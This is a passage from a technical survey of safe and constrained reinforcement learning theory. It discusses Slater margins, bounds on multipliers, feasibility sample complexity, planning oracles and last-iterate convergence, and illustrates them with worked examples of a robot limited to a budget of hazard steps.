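At that setting, one action in ten is still random after 10,000 rounds. With $\gamma=0.99$, the exploration term alone stays above the trivial bound for about five billion rounds. For positive-part violation, the bound with exploration included is of order $K^{7/8}$, so halving the bound on average violation takes 256 times as many rounds. Each round starts from a state that the previous policy would visit. Reaching that state takes about 100 steps at $\gamma=0.99$, and the bounds omit the costs of those steps.

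Huang and colleagues instead keep exploration itself within the budget. They point out that this requires prior information, because a learner without any will sometimes take a harmful action. Their algorithm starts from a baseline policy known to be safe with some slack. It runs another policy only if that policy's estimated cost, plus a bound on the estimation error, leaves room in the budget for random actions. With high probability, every policy it runs while exploring meets the budget in expectation.

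There is little room for random actions. Suppose the baseline spends 10 steps per episode in hazards and the budget is 25. The analysis allows for the worst case, in which a single random action could put the agent in hazards for the whole episode of 1,000 steps, so the algorithm can take fewer than one random action per 67 episodes on average. MFRLC takes 2,000 random actions per round. Huang and colleagues still match the sample complexity of unconstrained exploration up to constant factors, though the constants are presumably large with so little slack. Their algorithm explores first and optimizes reward afterwards, so the result is not a regret bound.

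### Compared with a deep cost critic

A deep cost critic also learns its features. Its last hidden layer corresponds to $\phi$ and its output weights to $w$, but gradient descent adjusts both at once. MFRLC also changes its features every round, but it then recomputes the features of all stored data, refits the weights and rebuilds the bonus, and its proof covers every map the search could have chosen. A deep critic only takes a few gradient steps and has no bonus. If the reward and cost critics share an encoder, a step that improves the reward estimate can also change the cost estimate. Freezing the features prevents this but again raises the question of how they were chosen. In either case, nobody can check the theorem's requirement that the network's class contain the true map.

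Liu and colleagues tested a neural version of MFRLC in which the network learns to predict the next observation instead of searching over test functions. The task is a chain of states shown as noisy images. One action moves the agent forward, one keeps it in place, and a hazard action incurs a cost of 1 and either moves the agent back or ends in failure. Reaching the end gives a reward of 1, and the cost budget is 1. With eight steps, MFRLC reached a best reward of 0.69 with a cumulative violation of 207. A Lagrangian policy gradient method, whose cost critic is a linear output on a shared encoder, reached a best reward of 0.02 with a cumulative violation of 747. With twelve steps, MFRLC's reward fell to 0.02. A random sequence of actions completes the twelve-step chain about once in 530,000 tries.

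These results are evidence that learned features help with exploration from images. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the hazard action never helps the agent. The best policy has zero cost, so reward and safety do not conflict. Costs are also common in this task, since a random policy takes the hazard action a third of the time.

If a robot meets its budget of 25 in a 1,000-step episode, at most 2.5% of steps have a cost. A batch of 512 steps then contains at most about 13 of them, or two or three if the robot improves to 5 hazard steps per episode. At that rate, a model that always predicts zero cost has a mean squared error of only 0.005. As the policy gets better at avoiding hazards, its own data therefore do less to correct a critic that no longer predicts their cost.

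The low-rank theory has a similar problem, because its prediction error is an average over the data. If a hazard region makes up a fraction $q$ of the data, the squared error inside it can be $1/q$ times the average. Since the average squared error falls like $1/\sqrt k$, guaranteeing a given accuracy in a region with 1% of the data takes 10,000 times as many rounds as guaranteeing it on average. With maximum likelihood, it takes 100 times as many, because the error falls like $1/k$.

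## The Slater margin and the size of the multiplier

The Slater margin does not depend on features or networks. It is a property of the environment and the budget,

$$\zeta=b-\min_{\pi}V_c^{\pi},$$

and it limits how high the price on cost ever has to go. When even the safest policy uses almost the whole budget, the price may have to be enormous, and the guarantees need far more data.

### How large the multiplier can be

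Let $\lambda^*$ be the optimal multiplier, the value of $\lambda$ that minimizes the agent's best achievable Lagrangian. The bound on $\lambda^*$ starts from strong duality, meaning that the best achievable Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ equals the reward of the best policy that meets the budget. Strong duality holds because a policy's reward and cost are both weighted sums of how often it visits each state and action, so the CMDP can be written as a linear program. Strong duality does not require a margin. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* proves it for average-reward problems with finitely many states and actions whenever some policy meets the budget, and uses the margin only to bound $\lambda^*$.

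Let $\pi_s$ be the safest policy, with cost $b-\zeta$. The best achievable Lagrangian is at least the Lagrangian of this one policy, so

$$V_r^{\pi^*}=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda^*)\;\ge\;L(\pi_s,\lambda^*)=V_r^{\pi_s}+\lambda^*\zeta,$$

and therefore

$$\lambda^*\le\frac{V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_s}}{\zeta}\le\frac H\zeta.$$

If the robot's safest policy has a cost of 5, the margin is 20 and $\lambda^*$ is at most 50. If its safest policy has a cost of 24, the margin is 1 and $\lambda^*$ can be as high as 1,000, so avoiding one hazard step may be worth a whole episode's reward.

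The middle expression can be much smaller than $H/\zeta$. In the two-route example, the best policy earns 15, the long route earns 10 and the margin is 25, so the middle expression is $5/25=0.2$, exactly the multiplier at which the routes tie. $H/\zeta$ is 40, so an algorithm given only $H$ and $\zeta$ has to allow for a multiplier 200 times too large.

Without a Slater margin, the multiplier has no upper bound. Suppose the limit is 25 hazard steps. The safest route averages exactly 25 and earns no reward, while another route averages 25.001 and earns 1,000. Only the safest route meets the limit, and keeping the robot on it takes a multiplier of one million.

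### From a Lagrangian gap to a violation

Primal-dual proofs usually bound regret and violation together. They show that some policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies

$$V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\bar\pi}+U\,\big[V_c^{\bar\pi}-b\big]_+\le G,$$

where $U$ is the highest multiplier the algorithm allows and $G$ is the Lagrangian gap. In an online run, $\bar\pi$ draws one of the run's policies at random, so its values are the averages over the run. A small $G$ does not by itself rule out a large overrun, because a policy that overspends may also earn more than $\pi^*$.

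Strong duality limits how much more. Write $x$ for the overrun $[V_c^{\bar\pi}-b]_+$. If $x>0$, then

$$V_r^{\pi^*}\ge L(\bar\pi,\lambda^*)=V_r^{\bar\pi}-\lambda^*x,$$

so overspending by $x$ buys at most $\lambda^*x$ of extra reward. Substituting this into the gap gives $(U-\lambda^*)\,x\le G$, and whenever $U>\lambda^*$,

$$x\le\frac{G}{U-\lambda^*}.$$

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) use this lemma, which they credit to Jain and colleagues, to bound the constraint violation of their algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*.

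If the margin is 20 and $U$ is 100, a gap of 100 units of reward allows an overrun of at most 2 hazard steps. If $U$ is below $\lambda^*$, the lemma gives no bound, because the overrun may never shrink. In the two-route example with the multiplier capped at 0.1, the short route has the larger Lagrangian at every allowed multiplier, so the robot takes it in every episode and uses twice its budget however long it trains.

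In the analysis of Ghosh and colleagues, a small margin loosens the bound on reward regret but leaves the bound on net violation almost unchanged. Their cap, $\xi=2H/\zeta$, is large when the margin is small, and the dual drift of up to $\xi H\sqrt K$ grows with it. The violation bound divides this drift by $\xi-\lambda^*$, which is at least $\xi/2$, so the drift adds at most $2H\sqrt K$ whatever the margin. The regret bound has no such division and keeps a term of $H^2\sqrt K/\zeta$. For the robot, that term falls below the trivial bound after 2,500 episodes with a margin of 20 and after a million with a margin of 1.

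### Relaxed and strict feasibility

The number of samples needed changes when the final policy must not exceed the budget at all. Vaswani and colleagues study a discounted problem with $S$ states and $A$ actions and a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action. Their algorithm estimates the transitions, then runs a primal-dual loop inside the estimated model. The returned policy must earn within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward in both settings they consider. *Relaxed feasibility* allows it to exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$, while *strict feasibility* requires it to stay within the budget.

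Relaxed feasibility takes on the order of $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ samples, as many as the unconstrained problem. This bound does not depend on the Slater margin because the algorithm plans with a budget loosened by $3\varepsilon/8$. The loosened problem has a margin of at least $3\varepsilon/8$, so its optimal multiplier is at most of order $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ even if the true margin is zero.

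To ensure strict feasibility, the algorithm has to tighten the budget by an amount $\Delta$ that covers the error in its cost estimates. Each unit of tightening reduces reward by up to $\lambda^*$, so the loss is of order $\Delta/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$. To keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, the cost estimates must be accurate to order $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, which takes on the order of $SA/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ samples. Vaswani and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

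An example with two routes shows where the factor comes from. Suppose the budget is 25 hazard steps, the safest route incurs 24 and earns nothing, and a fast route incurs 26 and earns 1,000. The best policy uses each route half the time and earns 500. If the fast route incurred 25.9 hazard steps, the robot could use it 52.6% of the time and earn 526. An agent that can't tell 25.9 from 26 and must respect the budget has to assume 26, so it may give up 26 units of reward over a tenth of a hazard step. If the routes incurred 5 and 45 hazard steps instead, the same uncertainty would reduce the reward by about 1.3. The lower bound uses a family of problems in which a tiny difference in one transition probability has little effect on reward without the constraint and a much larger effect with it.

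If the robot's 25 hazard steps are spread evenly over the episode, its discounted cost at $\gamma=0.99$ is 2.5, and margins of 20 steps and 1 step become 2 and 0.1. Requiring strict feasibility then multiplies the sample bound by about 2,500 for the larger margin and by a million for the smaller one. The number of multiplier updates grows even faster as the margin shrinks, like $1/\zeta^4$.

Two later papers find the same factor of $1/\zeta^2$ in other settings. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2026) covers linear CMDPs with $d$ known features. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) covers long-run averages. For that paper, $\tau$ in the table is the sum of a bound on how long the environment takes to settle and a bound on how much the starting state can matter.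 All entries are orders of growth and leave out logarithms.

| Work | Relaxed | Strict | Lower bound for strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | $SA/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | Same as the upper bound |
| Liu, Yang and Vaswani | $d^2/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ | $d^2/((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | $d^2/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ |
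| Wei and colleagues | $SA\tau/\varepsilon^2$ | $SA\tau/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ | Same, if the algorithm samples all pairs equally |

In the average-reward setting, the budget is a rate per step. The robot's budget is 0.025, so its Slater margin can't exceed 0.025, no matter how safely it can drive. Requiring strict feasibility therefore adds a factor of at least 1,600.

The linear result also shows how accurate a cost critic has to be. Liu, Yang and Vaswani assume a solver for ordinary reinforcement learning problems and a subroutine that estimates a policy's cost, with errors governed by a single number $f$. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy exceeds the budget by at most $6f$. Under strict feasibility, they tighten the budget by $4f$ and require $f\le\zeta/6$ so that the tightened problem keeps some margin. The returned policy then loses at most $16f/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$ in reward.

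For the robot with a discounted margin of 2, that loss is $800f$. The neural critics that Fujimoto and colleagues trained on on-policy Humanoid data had an average error of 2% of the true value. For a discounted cost of 2.5, that is an error of 0.05, and the theorem allows a loss of 40 out of a possible 100. With a margin of 0.1, the theorem doesn't apply, because 0.05 is three times the permitted error.

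### Zero violation from a known safe policy

To avoid violations while it is still learning, an agent needs a strictly safe policy that it can run. Knowing the margin is not enough. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, analyze both cases for tabular problems. An agent that knows a strictly safe policy and its cost can, with high probability, meet the budget in every episode. An agent that knows only the cost of such a policy can keep its net violation below a constant that does not grow with $K$. It does this by adding to the estimated cost an allowance that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt k$ in episode $k$, which makes $\lambda$ rise sooner. In both cases the regret is of order $\sqrt K$ divided by the known margin.

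*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, by Kitamura and colleagues, extends the guarantee of safety in every episode to linear CMDPs. Its algorithm raises the cost critic's estimates where data are scarce, instead of lowering them as Ghosh and colleagues do, so that with high probability the critic never underestimates the cost. In each episode, the algorithm searches by bisection for a small $\lambda$ whose softmax policy stays within the budget according to this pessimistic critic. If even the largest $\lambda$ in the search range fails, it runs the known safe policy, and the data from that episode reduce the critic's pessimism about safe behaviour.

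This caution can stop the agent from trying the best policy. The algorithm compensates with a second bonus on reward, of order $dH^2/\zeta$, and the proof compares the agent with a mixture of the safe policy and $\pi^*$. The smaller the margin, the less of $\pi^*$ the mixture can contain while the agent is uncertain about cost. The regret is of order $\sqrt{d^5H^8K}/\zeta$, plus a term that grows like $1/\zeta^2$ and hardly depends on $K$. A lower bound for the one-step version of the problem shows that regret of order $1/\zeta^2$ is unavoidable, but whether the $\sqrt K$ term needs the factor $1/\zeta$ is an open question.

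The algorithm falls back on the safe policy in at most order $d^3H^4/\zeta^2$ episodes. For the robot with 64 features and a margin of 20, this is about $6.6\times10^{14}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. No feasible run has that many episodes, so the robot could repeat its safe policy for the whole run without violating the bound. The algorithm searches for $\lambda$ over values up to order $dH^4/\zeta^2$, or about $1.6\times10^{11}$, although $\lambda^*$ is at most 50.

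All of this depends on the cost critic not underestimating cost. In a linear CMDP, the bonus guarantees this. The neural cost critics that Gao and colleagues measured consistently underestimated cost, and with such a critic the same search would accept unsafe policies.

### When nobody knows the margin

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) points out that the Slater margin is hard to estimate in practice, but that an algorithm can work with any positive lower bound on it by using more samples. With several constraints, the margin is the largest minimum slack that any single policy achieves across them, so it is positive only if one policy leaves room under every budget.

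The direct way to estimate the Slater margin is to ignore the reward and solve for the lowest cost. Vaswani and colleagues estimate the lowest cost to a resolution of $1/(1-\gamma)$, halve the resolution in each round, and stop once the estimated margin is at least nine times the resolution. The estimate is then within 20% of the true margin with high probability. For a discounted margin of 2 at $\gamma=0.99$, the resolution starts at 100 and the rule stops in the tenth round, at about 0.2. The procedure takes on the order of $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ samples, which at this $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon=1$ is 10,000 times smaller than the bound for strict feasibility. If the true margin is zero, the rule never stops, so the procedure cannot show that there is no margin.

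*Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in $q_\pi$-realizable Constrained MDPs* (2024) suggests the same step, running the planner once on the constraint alone, when values are linear in known features. If the margin $\zeta$ is much smaller than the accuracy $\varepsilon$ the algorithm can reach, the paper describes $\varepsilon$ as a reasonable substitute for $\zeta$. Both methods need an accurate estimate of the safest policy's cost. An error $\omega$ in the function class shifts this estimate, and more data does not remove the shift.

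Searching for the safest policy is harmless in a simulator, but a robot learning in the real world may exceed its budget during the search. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) addresses this with an algorithm called MA-OPS, which selects policies by an optimistic estimate of the largest attainable margin, then evaluates them pessimistically, allowing for uncertainty about both costs and transitions. The search stops when the certified margin is at least half the optimistic estimate. After that, regret scales with one over the true margin, up to constants, even if the initial safe policy had a much smaller margin.

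In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that does not know a strictly safe policy or its costs likewise estimates both first, then learns with a constant bound on violation. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) assumes only that a strictly safe policy exists, and its agent does not know the policy or the margin.

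When the agent has only a fixed dataset, it can still try to certify a margin. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, do so for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's comparisons of its responses. Their constraint requires the expected welfare of a protected group to reach a threshold $J_{\min}$. They fit a welfare model $\hat r$ to the group's comparisons and take the policy $\tilde\pi$ that gives each prompt the response with the highest estimated welfare. The certificate is

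$$\rho_{\text{cert}}=\mathbb E_{\tilde\pi}[\hat r]-J_{\min}-w(\tilde\pi),$$

where $w(\tilde\pi)$ is a confidence width that shrinks as the comparisons cover the relevant features better. If $\rho_{\text{cert}}$ is positive, then with high probability Slater's condition holds with at least that margin. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the estimated welfare is 0.8. A width of 0.1 certifies a margin of 0.2, while a width of 0.4 certifies nothing, although a margin may well exist.

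Because $\tilde\pi$ picks the responses with the highest estimates, it favours responses whose welfare the model overestimates, much as a constrained agent favours actions whose cost its critic underestimates. The width accounts for this overestimation because it holds for all policies at once, but it requires welfare to be linear in a known feature map. Latham and Moharrami warn that it does not automatically apply to neural reward models trained together with their features. Comparisons also identify only differences in welfare. Adding a constant to every response's welfare changes no comparison but shifts the margin by that constant, so the zero point has to be set by other means.

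Each response here is a single action, so the certificate needs neither a Bellman backup nor the completeness assumption. A similar certificate for the robot would need a confidence width on the long-run cost of a policy that the data may not cover. The proofs that provide such a width rely on the assumptions in the earlier sections.

### The margin inside the network's policy class

A trained network can only reach policies that its architecture can represent, so the relevant margin is the budget minus the lowest cost any of those policies achieves. This margin can't be larger than $\zeta$ and may be much smaller. If the robot starts outside the hazards, it can park and incur zero cost, so $\zeta$ is 25. But a policy network that always adds some random noise to its actions can't park, and may drift into hazards for 24 steps per episode. Its margin would then be 1, which raises the bound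 on $\lambda^*$ from 40 to 1,000.

The two derivations above also fare differently when the policy class is restricted. The bound on $\lambda^*$ survives, with the smaller margin in place of $\zeta$, because the best Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ is at most the best reward without any constraint, which is at most $H$. The violation lemma needs strong duality, which can fail for a class that does not contain the mixtures of its policies. If the best Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$ exceeds the reward of the best safe policy in the class by $g$, the same steps give

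$$x\le\frac{G+g}{U-\lambda^*}.$$

The extra term does not shrink with more data.

The standard Lagrangian loop doesn't measure either margin. OmniSafe, like SafePO, is a library of deep safe RL algorithms. Its *Lagrange Multiplier* documentation describes the upper bound on $\lambda$ as an optional setting that defaults to none. A variant with a PID controller, which also reacts to the current size of the overrun and its rate of change, takes a maximum penalty as a setting. Neither version has an input for the margin, so the user has to guess any cap. A cap below $\lambda^*$ leaves the agent over budget, as in the two-route example.

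Without a cap, the length of training limits $\lambda$ instead. With SafePO's learning rate of 0.035 and a steady overrun of 10 hazard steps, $\lambda$ rises by 0.35 per update, reaching 50 after about 140 updates and 1,000 after about 2,900. A small margin can therefore look like slow learning. A large $\lambda$ also takes long to come down, which contributes to its oscillation in experiments.

Estimating the margin of a network's class would not be hard in a simulator. One would train the same network to minimize cost alone and measure its cost in fresh episodes. If 100 test episodes had an average cost of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, the margin would very likely be at least 18. The optimizer may miss the safest policy in the class, but then the estimate is too low, which only makes the cap of $2H/\zeta$ larger than necessary. This method uses observed costs instead of a critic, so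 it avoids the errors that make the other methods unreliable for neural networks.

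## Planning oracles, averaged policies and the policy that is deployed

Training a network to minimize cost alone reveals the margin only if the optimizer comes close to the safest policy. Theorists often avoid this difficulty by assuming planning oracles, which can plan over every model that fits the data, solve max-min problems over function classes, or find the best policy for a fixed $\lambda$.

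### Planning over every plausible model

In each episode, Efroni and colleagues' algorithm OptCMDP builds a confidence set of transition probabilities consistent with the data. It then searches for the policy and transition probabilities that together give the highest expected reward within the budget. This search would normally be hard because the two unknowns are multiplied together. OptCMDP avoids the product by using as variables the joint probabilities of visiting state $s$, taking action $a$ and moving to $s'$. The budget constraint and the limits on the transition probabilities are linear in these variables, so the oracle is an ordinary linear program.

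The program has on the order of $S^2|\mathcal A|H$ variables. If the robot's readings are rounded to give $10^{10}$ states, with five actions and 1,000 steps, that is $5\times10^{23}$ variables. A simpler version adds an exploration bonus to a single estimated model and needs only $S|\mathcal A|H$ variables, but that is still $5\times10^{13}$. The oracle runs in polynomial time, but it is practical only for problems small enough to tabulate.

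Optimistic policies are harder to compute with linear function approximation. *Achieving Sub-Linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2023) studies linear CMDPs in which reward and cost are long-run averages. Its first algorithm, which the paper describes as computationally inefficient, has regret and violation bounds of order $\sqrt{d^3T}$ for $d$ features and $T$ steps. Its efficient primal-dual variant has bounds of order $(dT)^{3/4}$. For 64 features and $10^8$ steps, the efficient variant's bound is about four times larger, ignoring constants, and the ratio grows with $T$.

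### Searching over function classes

Algorithms for general function classes achieve optimism by searching over critics. GOLF, for example, picks the most optimistic critic whose Bellman loss is close to the lowest loss any critic in the class reaches on the same targets. Checking a single candidate therefore requires minimizing over the whole class. The feature search of Liu and colleagues has a similar structure, since a feature map has to predict even the worst-case test function well. Enumeration solves these problems when the class is finite, but an exact solution can be infeasible to compute when the weights are continuous.

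*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) considers unconstrained problems with deterministic transitions, where the optimal state values and action values are both linear in $d$ known features. A polynomial number of samples is enough to find a good policy in these problems. But the paper proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can find one, even with two actions per state, unless NP = RP, which very few complexity theorists believe.

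Their proof encodes a version of 3-SAT, a standard hard logic problem, in the environment. Each state assigns true or false to a set of variables, and the agent sees a clause of three variables that the assignment violates. Each action flips one of the three. At least one of them must differ from the solution, so some action always brings the agent closer to it, and the agent gets a large reward for reaching it. An algorithm that quickly found a good policy would therefore also quickly solve the logic problem, which has about $10^{30}$ possible assignments when there are 100 variables. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthened the result to a lower bound on computing time that is exponential in the feature dimension and the horizon, under the conjecture that 3-SAT itself takes exponential time.

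The sample-efficient algorithms for this setting have to search over value functions, so a fast general solver for those searches would contradict the theorem. The theorem concerns the worst case, which may never arise when training a network on driving tasks. Karimi and Tan, whose hardness results cover softmax policies, also note that efficient algorithms exist if every policy's values are linear and a simulator can sample any state and action.

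### The best response to a fixed price

With $\lambda$ fixed, the agent faces an unconstrained problem with reward $r-\lambda c$, and in the tabular case dynamic programming finds the exact best response. Vaswani and colleagues use this best response as their policy update and need of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ updates to solve their estimated model to accuracy $\varepsilon$. They remark that many methods would work for updating the multiplier, but that their bounds depend heavily on the exact best response. Deep safe RL instead combines a textbook multiplier update with an approximate policy update.

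A best response to one Lagrange multiplier does not always solve the constrained problem, because the optimal policy may have to randomize. Suppose the robot passes three optional shortcuts in every episode. They earn 30, 50 and 60 extra units of reward and add 5, 10 and 15 hazard steps, and the budget is 25 hazard steps per episode. The best deterministic policy takes the last two and earns 110 extra units. Choosing the best subset is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard for an arbitrary number of shortcuts.

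The problem is easier if the robot may randomize. It ranks the shortcuts by reward per hazard step, takes the first two, and uses the remaining 10 steps of its budget by taking the third with probability 2/3, for an average reward of 120. If an engineer then switched off the randomness and kept only the most likely action, the robot would always take all three shortcuts and spend 30 steps in hazards.

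*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) describes how far this difficulty extends. Under a budget on expected cost, linear programming finds the best randomized policy in polynomial time. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard with one constraint, and with two constraints it is NP-hard even to find a deterministic policy that satisfies both. Other kinds of constraint, such as a limit on the probability that an episode exceeds 25 hazard steps, make the problem hard even for randomized policies.

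For small tabular problems with a fixed number of constraints, McMahan's algorithm runs in polynomial time, matches the best attainable reward and exceeds each budget by at most a chosen $\varepsilon$. It divides the remaining budget among the possible next states and rounds the amounts to a grid. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the same reward without exceeding a budget.

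### Softmax updates and PPO updates

The 2022 algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues needs neither a search over models nor a max-min search. Its softmax policy is nearly greedy, so it is close to a best response to the current $\lambda$.

Ding and colleagues do not need even that. Their algorithm only shifts the previous policy towards actions with a high combined score, and they prove that the resulting shortfalls add up to order $\sqrt K$ over the run. With 1,000 steps, five actions, $\lambda=1$ and 10,000 episodes, their step size is so small that the ratio between two actions' probabilities can change by a factor of at most 1.3 over the whole run.

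Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy update in PPO-Lag, takes several gradient steps on a recent batch. Its clipped objective removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% per update. If the robot with two routes takes the long route 1% of the time, and each update multiplies that probability by 1.2, reaching 50% takes 22 updates. During those updates, the plain multiplier rule with SafePO's learning rate of 0.035 raises $\lambda$ to about 15, although the two routes are equally good at $\lambda = 0.2$. $\lambda$ then takes at least 16 more updates to fall back to 0.2, and until it does, the policy keeps moving towards the long route. An exact best response would have switched routes as soon as $\lambda$ passed 0.2.

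In the proof, the loss appears in the policy gap. An exact best response to optimistic critics makes this gap at most zero. If the policy in episode $k$ falls short of the best Lagrangian value by $\delta_k$, the bound on regret plus weighted violation grows by $\sum_k\delta_k$. The bound stays useful only if the average of $\delta_k$ tends to zero. Ding and colleagues can prove that it does because their update is exact in every state. PPO updates the policy from sampled states and estimated critics. Changing the weights to improve the policy in one state also changes it in others, so no such proof covers PPO.

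Even a small shortfall in the Lagrangian can hide a large error in cost. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add to the objective an entropy bonus, a reward for randomness with weight $\tau$. They show that a policy within $\delta$ of the best response in this objective has a cost within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\tau(1-\gamma)^3}}$$

of the best response's cost. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\tau=0.1$, keeping the difference below one unit of discounted cost takes a $\delta$ of at most $5\times10^{-8}$. Most problems are probably kinder than this, but the example with two routes shows the danger. Near $\lambda=0.2$, the routes have almost the same Lagrangian and costs of 0 and 50.

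### A policy that alternates

An exact best response would not make the final policy safe either. Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0.19 in the same example, with a step size of 0.001 and a budget of 25. The best response is the short route, which costs 50, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.025 to 0.215. The best response is now the long route, which costs 0, so $\lambda$ falls back to 0.19 and the cycle repeats forever. The table compares this robot after 10,000 episodes with one that follows the optimal policy, which picks a route by a fair coin toss in every episode.

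| | Alternating robot | Coin-tossing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected cost | 25 | 25 |
| Net violation | 0 | 0 |
| Positive-part violation | 125,000 | 0 |
| Expected cost of the last policy | 0 (50 if stopped one episode earlier) | 25 |

The two robots spend about the same number of steps in hazards, and both exceed 25 steps in about half of their episodes. Positive-part violation is calculated from each policy's expected cost, not the cost of each episode, so it doesn't penalize the coin toss. The alternating robot is worse because it never follows a policy whose expected cost equals its average.

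Most primal-dual guarantees apply to that average, the *mixture policy*, which draws one of the run's policies at random and follows it for a whole episode. Vaswani and colleagues prove their bounds for this policy, as does *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*. Lu and colleagues object that a mixture takes a lot of memory and meets its budget only on average over the draw.

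Storing the policies is a minor problem for a small robot. A network with 60 inputs and two layers of 256 units has about 80,000 weights, so 10,000 copies fit in about 3 gigabytes. Drawing one of the policies at random is a more serious problem, because if a manufacturer drew one for each robot, half the robots would spend 50 steps in hazards in every episode.

In a table, there is an exact way to turn the mixture into a single policy. One averages the visit frequencies $q_h(s,a)$ of all the policies and sets

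$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{q_h(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}q_h(s,a')},$$

the formula with which Efroni and colleagues read a policy off a linear program. Each policy then counts in a state in proportion to how often it goes there. Averaging the weights of neural networks does not have this effect.

### Bounds that do not allow cancellation

The linear programming methods of Efroni and colleagues avoid cancellation because they solve the whole constrained problem in every episode. Each policy meets the budget in the optimistic model, so its true overrun is at most the model's error, which shrinks with data. Efroni and colleagues suspected that the weaker bounds for their multiplier methods came from the methods themselves rather than the proofs.

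*Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2024) applies the same idea to linear CMDPs. In every episode, its algorithm raises $\lambda$ from zero until the estimated cost falls to the budget or $\lambda$ reaches $\sqrt K$. Regret and positive-part violation are both of order $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$, and the proof does not use a Slater margin. However, the increments of $\lambda$ must be small enough not to skip the right multiplier, and the increment that ensures this shrinks by a factor of $d$ for each extra step in the episode. With $d = 64$ features and ten steps per episode, the algorithm may have to try more than $10^{16}$ multipliers per episode.

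*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* instead damps the oscillation by adding an entropy bonus to the Lagrangian, along with a quadratic penalty that pulls $\lambda$ towards zero. In simulations with five states, five actions and five steps, the undamped method kept violating the constraint, while the damped one settled. Changing the learning rate changed the speed of the undamped method's oscillations but not their size.

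The positive-part bound is of order $K^{0.93}$ over $K$ episodes, so the bound on average violation shrinks as $K^{-0.07}$, and halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. Ignoring constants, the bound allows more than half of 10,000 episodes to exceed the budget by a full hazard step. The simulations used hand-tuned settings because the theorem's settings need very many episodes to show a benefit.

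| Work | Setting | Positive-part violation | Slater margin | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | Table | $\sqrt K$ | Not needed | Linear program each episode |
| Ghosh and colleagues, 2024 | Linear CMDP | $\sqrt K$ | Not needed | Exponential in $H$ |
| *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* | Table | $K^{0.93}$ | Needed | Policy evaluation each episode |
| Yu and colleagues | Linear CMDP | $\sqrt K$ | Not needed | Efficient for any number of states |

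With the 2026 result of Yu and colleagues, the violation bound for an efficient primal-dual method in linear CMDPs no longer has to let safe policies offset unsafe ones. The new bound sums only the positive part of each policy's violation. This limits how many policies in a run can be badly unsafe, but the last policy can still be one of them.

### Guarantees for the last policy

A *last-iterate* guarantee bounds the regret and violation of the final policy alone. An entropy bonus makes this possible by removing the sudden switch at a tie. With the bonus, the best response of the robot with two routes at $\lambda=0.2$ is to take each route half the time, and its cost changes gradually as $\lambda$ moves away from 0.2. An error of 0.001 in $\lambda$ changes the cost by about 0.6 hazard steps at $\tau=1$ and by about 6 at $\tau=0.1$. A smaller $\tau$ distorts the reward objective less but requires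 a more accurate $\lambda$.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* used this idea to prove last-iterate convergence for tabular problems with a known model, in order $\varepsilon^{-10}$ iterations for accuracy $\varepsilon$. Lu and colleagues reduced this to order $\varepsilon^{-5}$ for discounted problems, with a single natural-gradient step on the policy per multiplier update. One step is enough because $\lambda$ moves slowly, so the previous policy is already close to the new best response. At $\gamma=0.99$, each step is only guaranteed to shrink the remaining error by 0.5%, so the step size for $\lambda$ has to be of order $\varepsilon^4$. If the algorithm starts from an accurate solution for the initial $\lambda$, the iteration count falls to order $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$.

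These results assume a Slater margin, and the main theorems also assume exact action values. The algorithm ends with a recovery run that solves the entropy-regularized problem from scratch at the final $\lambda$, so it returns the policy from that run, not the last one from the training loop.

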